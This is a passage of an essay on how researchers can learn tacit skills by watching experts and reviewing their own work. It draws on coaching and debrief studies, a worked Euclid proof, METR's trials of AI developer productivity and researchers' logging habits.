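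Allan Collins, John Seely Brown and Susan Newman (1989) proposed a theory of teaching called cognitive apprenticeship, which centers on making an expert's thinking visible. One of their examples is the mathematician Alan Schoenfeld, who invited students to bring problems to class for him to attempt on the spot, so that they would see him struggle. Nanda and Gowers choose their own problems, so they are less likely to struggle. Schoenfeld's students also solved problems themselves while he coached them. The evidence for cognitive apprenticeship supports a combination of watching, trying and getting help, and a video provides only the watching.

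Very little of this research involved scientists. But in the 1990s the psychologist Kevin Dunbar spent a year with four molecular biology laboratories and taped their meetings. He found that a lot of the important reasoning took place in group discussion, more than half of the experimental results he tracked were unexpected, and the scientists often drew analogies with closely related experiments. When he asked them later how they had arrived at an idea, they often didn't remember the analogies. This helps Steinhardt's case, because it means recordings can capture reasoning that scientists would leave out of a paper, interview or memoir. His findings also suggest that filming laboratory meetings would be more useful than filming a lone researcher, since people in meetings already have to say what they think. But Dunbar did not test whether watching the tapes made anyone a better scientist.

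### Learning taste from a mentor

Nanda himself doesn't rely mainly on film study. In 2025 he published advice on research taste, which he defines broadly to include choosing problems, designing experiments, and noticing which anomalies matter. He compares developing it to training a neural network on very little data, because a researcher may wait months to learn whether an idea was good. A mentor can give the researcher an answer right away.

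Nanda recommends guessing what a mentor will say before asking a question, such as which of two experiments to run and why. If the mentor disagrees, the student should find out what knowledge or rule of thumb they were missing, then paraphrase the mentor's reasoning until they have it right. Nanda calls this paraphrasing one of his most effective ways of learning from people. Steinhardt mentions modelling one's advisor only in passing, and Nanda's exercise gives students a way to practise it every week. Nanda also suggests predicting a paper's methods and results before reading on, but warns that published papers are a biased sample and that even great ones contain flaws.

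Nanda's advice also gives some support to both sides of the dispute in the comments. He thinks improving one part of taste often improves the others, which favours Steinhardt's view that judging papers is good training. But he also thinks taste often transfers poorly between fields, as the commenter argued.

Recordings have a smaller role. In *How to Become a Mechanistic Interpretability Researcher*, Nanda (2025) recommends that beginners watch his research walkthroughs to see what exploring a problem looks like and how fast to go. He suggests making a new plot every few minutes if the experiments are quick enough. He writes that beginners often feel they should always have a plan, but that he often spends more than half of a project trying to figure out what is happening. Video easily shows a researcher's pace and tolerance of confusion, which are hard to convey in writing. Even so, he wants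 people to start small projects of their own within a month and to put off worrying about taste.

### Who took up the post

*The Best Tacit Knowledge Videos on Every Subject* is the only clear case of anyone building on Steinhardt's post. It refers readers to him and to the writer Cedric Chin for practical advice on using the videos, but doesn't show that anyone followed that advice. The list's compiler later asked readers for examples of the videos being useful, and was still unsure whether people were benefiting or just enjoying the novelty.

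No training programme or research group is known to credit the post for its methods. Nanda does not mention it when he explains why he made his recording, though his reasons are close to Steinhardt's. Matuschak cannot have got the idea from the post, because he streamed his note-writing in May 2020, more than a year before it appeared. *Andyʼs working notes* also lists a December 2019 talk he gave on taking knowledge work seriously, alongside notes comparing knowledge workers with athletes and musicians.

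## Reviewing one's own work

Steinhardt's second habit, act-reflect-ask, applies the same scrutiny to one's own decisions. In his sports example, he looks back after a point, picks out one of the dozens of decisions he made during play, and imagines a better choice, which gives him a little practice without a ball. When he can't see how an opponent beat him, he can ask a teammate, who may have had a better view, or the opponent, who knows what they were trying to do.

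In research, Steinhardt suggests using the habit whenever you see a proof, experiment or idea that you might not have thought of yourself. You first look for a change in your thinking that would reliably produce such ideas, and if you can't find one, you talk to the presenter. After giving a talk, he advises asking an audience member privately what worked, since a speaker can't tell by introspection where a listener got lost. After attending a seminar, you can compare notes with others on what was convincing. Steinhardt admits this isn't quite act-reflect-ask, because someone else gave the seminar, but it checks your judgment against other people's. The last practice is a weekly review of what felt inefficient.

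### An example from Euclid

Steinhardt doesn't work through a proof, but Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes is a good one to try. Take any finite list of primes, multiply them together and add one:

N = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ + 1

Dividing N by any prime on the list leaves a remainder of 1, so none of them divides it. But every whole number above 1 has a prime factor, so N must have one that is missing from the list. Therefore, no finite list of primes can be complete. For example, the list 2, 3, 5 gives 31, which is prime. If the list is 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, then N is 30,031, the product of the primes 59 and 509, neither of which is on the list.

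A student can check every line of Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes and still have no idea why anyone would multiply the primes and add one. Reflecting on the proof means looking for a way someone could have found it without knowing the answer. The goal is a prime that isn't on a given finite list, and there is no convenient formula for producing one. But any number above 1 that no listed prime divides will do, because all its prime factors must be new. If the list contains only 2 and 3, trial and error gives 5, 7, 11 and 13, which are all next to a multiple of 6. This suggests multiplying the listed primes and adding one, since the product is divisible by every prime on the list and the next number therefore can't be divisible by any of them.

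The general habit might be to ask what easier result would be enough, then try small cases until a pattern appears. A narrower lesson is that a number divisible by everything on a list is a useful starting point. One test of the narrower lesson is to find 1,000 consecutive whole numbers with no primes among them. The starting point is 1,001!, the product of all the whole numbers from 1 to 1,001. Adding 2 gives a multiple of 2, adding 3 gives a multiple of 3, and so on up to 1,001. A student who remembered only "multiply and add one" would probably miss this solution.

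The lesson also has limits, and asking someone can help the student past them. Suppose the student wants to show that infinitely many primes leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, as 5 and 13 do. The obvious adaptation, taking the listed primes, multiplying their product by 4 and adding one, can fail to produce a new prime of this kind. Starting from 5, it gives 21, whose prime factors, 3 and 7, both leave a remainder of 3. More reflection may not help, because the student doesn't know that every odd prime factor of x² + 1 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. Someone who knows number theory can explain this in a sentence. The student can then double the product of the listed primes, square the result and add one. Starting from 5, this gives 101, a prime that leaves a remainder of 1.

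A reconstruction like this only has to give the student a method they could use next time, though Euclid may have found his proof in some other way. The only real way to test the method is to try it on a new problem.

### What a record adds to memory

In Steinhardt's sports version, a player reviews a point from memory seconds after it ends. A researcher looking back on a week has forgotten far more. Even experts who watch closely miss a lot. When Peter Laird and Laura Waters (2008) showed qualified football coaches 45 minutes of a match, the coaches recalled about 59% of the critical events.

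Partington (2023) found that coaches also misjudge themselves, often behaving very differently in training from how they think they do. *The impact of video feedback on professional youth football coaches* describes three seasons spent studying youth coaches at an English Premier League club. The coaches' behaviour changed over that time, but they were also taking professional courses and discussing their coaching with others, so the video feedback may not have been the cause.

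A recording can correct this kind of error because it captures things the person did not notice at the time. A written log can't capture those, but it preserves what the person was thinking, which a video of someone at a desk mostly misses. Talks are the only thing Steinhardt suggests recording, so recording or logging research sessions goes beyond his post.

The best evidence that skilled people misjudge their own work comes from *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), a randomised trial by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. The 16 software developers in the trial had worked on their projects for five years on average. They listed 246 real tasks, and each task was randomly assigned, with equal odds, to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, most developers used Cursor, a code editor with built-in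 AI, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

| Source of the estimate | Effect of allowing AI on time per task |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 39% less |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | 38% less |
| Developers' forecast | 24% less |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 20% less |
| Measured result | 19% more |

For a task that takes an hour without AI, the developers believed they needed 48 minutes with it, when they really needed about 71.

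The developers had a fair idea of which tasks would be long, since their forecasts for individual tasks correlated at about 0.6 with the actual times. They also reported the measured times themselves. But they misjudged the effect of AI, which none of them could observe directly because nobody did the same task both with and without it. Watching a recording of one session would not have revealed the slowdown, because finding it took random assignment and an average over many tasks.

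The developers usually recorded their screens, and the recordings showed how they spent their time. Becker and colleagues labelled 143 hours of video in steps of about ten seconds. They analysed 84 of those hours, after excluding cases such as broken recordings and those that disagreed too much with the reported times. When developers could use AI, they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information. They spent more of it prompting the AI, waiting for it and reviewing its output, and somewhat more of it idle. A developer could use a breakdown like this to review their own work, but the researchers did not test whether watching the recordings made anyone faster.

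The slowdown itself is out of date, because the trial tested tools from early 2025. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a second experiment, which METR began that August with 57 developers. METR estimated that AI reduced task times by 18% for the ten developers who returned from the first trial and by 4% for the new ones, though both uncertainty ranges included no effect. The true gains were probably larger, since 30% to 50% of developers said they had held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. Models have kept improving since. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published in November, people using Claude Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what people using the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight hours.

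Self-reports remain hard to trust even though AI now helps more. In early 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers. Their median estimates were that AI made them three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the question. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains in value of any group. Seven people gave at least two estimates of tenfold or more. METR could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

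People's estimates of their own time savings aren't always the highest, though. METR (2026) also had an AI judge estimate time savings from 5,305 logs of seven staff members' Claude Code sessions, and the estimates ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times. When several of the staff estimated their own savings for a few days, every answer was below the judge's figure. METR treats the judge's figures as a rough upper limit, partly because people use AI for tasks they wouldn't otherwise have bothered to do.

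### Reviewing alone or with a coach

Reviewing a performance soon afterwards seems to help people do better next time. Scott Tannenbaum and Christopher Cerasoli (2013) combined 46 samples, totalling 2,136 people, and found that debriefs improved performance by 0.67 standard deviations over a comparison condition. At that size, the average person who had a debrief would outperform about 75% of those who didn't. Nathanael Keiser and Winfred Arthur (2021) combined 61 studies and found a slightly larger effect of 0.79. Most studies of debriefs involve training exercises, simulations and medical or military teams, where it is usually clear soon afterwards how well people did. Researchers seldom find out that quickly, so the effect could be much smaller for them.

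A recording can add little to a debrief with an instructor. Georges Savoldelli and colleagues (2006) put 42 trainee anaesthetists through simulated emergencies. Those who discussed their performance with an instructor improved at non-technical skills such as teamwork and decision-making, while those who had no debrief did not. Watching the video as well made no clear difference. However, the instructor had seen the whole exercise and could point out what the trainee had missed. A research colleague usually hasn't watched the week's work, so a record should be more useful in reviewing research.

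Video seems to change what people talk about. Edutopia's *The Power of Watching Your Teaching on Replay* (2026) describes a 2025 study of teachers who recorded a lesson and discussed clips of difficult moments with colleagues. The teachers who used video analysed their teaching more deeply than those who relied on memory, had their thinking challenged more often and came away with specific recommendations. In one case, a colleague suggested introducing decimals with a number that students would find easier, and the teacher revised the lesson. These results don't show whether the students learned more.

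A larger trial, the Best Foot Forward project, did measure student learning. Thomas Kane and colleagues (2020) randomly assigned teachers at four American sites either to ordinary classroom observations or to submitting videos of their own lessons. Teachers who submitted videos found the follow-up meetings more supportive and could more often name something they had changed. But test results did not improve for the students they taught that year or the next. The researchers suggest that schools may need to give teachers more specific help with making changes. Matthew Kraft, David Blazar and Dylan Hogan (2018) found that programmes with coaching did better. Across 60 studies, these programmes raised the quality of teaching by 0.49 standard deviations and student achievement by 0.18, although many also included other training.

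Trials with surgeons also support combining video with coaching. Pritam Singh and colleagues (2015) randomly assigned 20 trainees to train with or without coaching based on videos of their simulated gallbladder removals. The coached group operated better on both the simulator and pig tissue, but took longer. Esther Bonrath and colleagues (2015) tested coaching with 18 surgical trainees who were operating on patients. The nine who received coaching, which included debriefs and feedback, later made a median of 10 technical errors in a procedure, compared with 18 for the nine in conventional training. Neither trial had a group that watched its own videos without a coach, so we can't tell from them how much the coach contributed.

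Sylvain Boet and colleagues (2011) tested that with 50 trainee anaesthetists. Half reviewed videos of their simulated emergencies with an instructor, and half reviewed them alone, using a rating scale for non-technical skills. Both groups improved by about the same amount. This counts against the idea that people always need a coach, but the trainees who worked alone had an expert-written list of what good performance looks like. Researchers can find similar lists for giving a talk or checking code, so they can probably review those alone. No such list exists for deciding whether to abandon a project, so Steinhardt's "ask" step is much more important there.

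### How researchers review their work

John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder whose algorithms are widely used to train AI systems, advises researchers to keep a written log of each day's ideas, experiments and results (*An Opinionated Guide to ML Research*, 2020). Every week or two, he rereads his entries, condenses them into a summary, and often checks whether he followed up on the previous week's ideas. While rereading, he often fills in a missing piece that hadn't occurred to him at the time.

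Schulman also uses the notebook to see where his time went. He thinks researchers more often give up on promising ideas too soon than persist too long. This pattern can't be seen in a single week, because each switch seems sensible at the time, but several months of entries can reveal a string of half-finished projects. As a rule of thumb, he says the entries should show plenty of small dead ends, but most of the time should have gone to projects that produced something, such as a paper or a blog post.

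Schulman's guide inspired *Logging Research*, a blog post in which Yaowen Ye compares reviewing a log to athletes watching replays and calls it "film study". The phrase may have come from Steinhardt, one of Ye's PhD advisors at Berkeley, though Ye credits only Schulman for the habit. Ye keeps a daily page with sections for next steps, completed work and random ideas, and finds that each note takes less than ten seconds. Ye asked GPT-4 to summarise a week of ideas, but got only a vague list of themes. Ye recommends sharing notebooks to help newer researchers, but neither Ye nor Schulman makes asking other people a regular part of the review.

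The computer scientist Cal Newport gets feedback by keeping projects small. In *Lab Notes*, written a month before he became a professor at Georgetown University, he describes working on two or three "little bets" at a time. Each takes less than a month, forces him to learn or produce something new, and ends in a talk or short write-up that others can react to. About one in three had led directly to something larger, but he had used the system for only a few months and didn't yet trust that figure. He also tallied the hours he spent on the bets, though he says in *Knowledge Workers are Bad at Working* that this method is often too vague. An hour count shows whether someone worked, but not whether they worked on the right thing or did it well.

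Raymond Arnold, a LessWrong developer, gives the most detailed procedure for the "reflect" step in his "Think It Faster" exercise, which is based on a habit that the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky described. After any problem that took a long time, you list the steps you took, then the fewest steps that a far more intelligent version of you might have needed. You shorten the first list and make the second more realistic, looking for skills or principles that would close the gap between them. You then choose one to three tasks in the coming week where the lesson might apply, and plan how to remember it.

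Arnold developed part of this after he spent three days designing an editing tool and a colleague then found a much better design in 20 minutes. He concluded that he should have tried the simplest design first and taken his slight difficulty in reading his own layout more seriously. He also considered that he could have gone to the colleague sooner. A commenter thought he was underrating that option, since "ask for help faster" is a very common answer to how one could have solved something sooner. *Think it Faster in AI* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025), which applies the exercise to machine learning, gives an example that fits the same lesson, in which a person can spend hours on buggy code before learning that someone solved the problem on a public forum five years ago.

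After about two years, Arnold reported that most of the value came from a five-minute version he does about three times a week. He thinks the exercise works best when it leads to a specific new habit, and he has hired an assistant who helps remind him of his new habits. He has also run the exercise at workshops, where it produced interesting results, but he suspects it helped participants less in the long term because they had no system for keeping up new habits. His evidence is his own impressions, which he acknowledges prove little.

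Another LessWrong post, the first in a sequence on becoming a better alignment researcher, recommends a cycle from the educational theorist David Kolb: have an experience, reflect on it, draw a general lesson, and test the lesson on something new. The author applies the cycle to a forum post whose writing had been delayed for months. On reflection, the author identified anxiety about criticism and noticed that other tasks got done sooner with a collaborator. As an experiment, the author proposed finding a co-writer and setting deadlines for each other. This version includes an explicit step for testing a lesson, which Steinhardt's lacks, but no explicit step for asking someone else.

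### The costs

Arnold tries to spend about 10% of his time improving how he works, and during working hours he allows himself only efforts that should help within a week. Watching recordings can easily take more than 10% of one's time, since a full day's video takes a day to watch at normal speed. Edutopia suggests that teachers choose one question in advance and record only five or ten minutes. A researcher could do the same with the first few minutes after an experiment fails.

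Some people find constant self-review harmful. A commenter on Arnold's post said a similar habit led to severe obsessive-compulsive disorder, which took up to two years to reduce. They found the idea of thinking correctly the first time especially paralysing. Milder self-consciousness is probably much more common. It put Cowen off watching himself, and Edutopia acknowledges that people can feel vulnerable when sharing a video. People may also behave differently, or choose safer work, if they think a manager will use the recordings to judge them.

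Screen recordings can also expose unpublished results, passwords or private messages, and colleagues may not want their half-formed ideas in a meeting permanently recorded. At an AI company, security rules may forbid recording altogether. A private written log avoids most of these problems, though it still needs protecting if it describes confidential work.

Researchers who review their work honestly can still draw the wrong lesson, because people judge decisions by how they turned out. Jonathan Baron and John Hershey (1988) asked people to rate decisions such as a doctor's choice to operate. They rated the same choice more favourably when the patient survived than when the patient died, although the doctor had known the same things in both cases. A researcher who skips an easy check and runs into no problems may similarly remember the decision as good judgment.

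Writing down a prediction before seeing the result makes it harder to explain away failures. Suppose a researcher records the chance that each small experiment will work, and gives 50 of them a 70% chance. About 35 should succeed. If only 20 do, the researcher has been overconfident, even if each failure seemed to have a good explanation.
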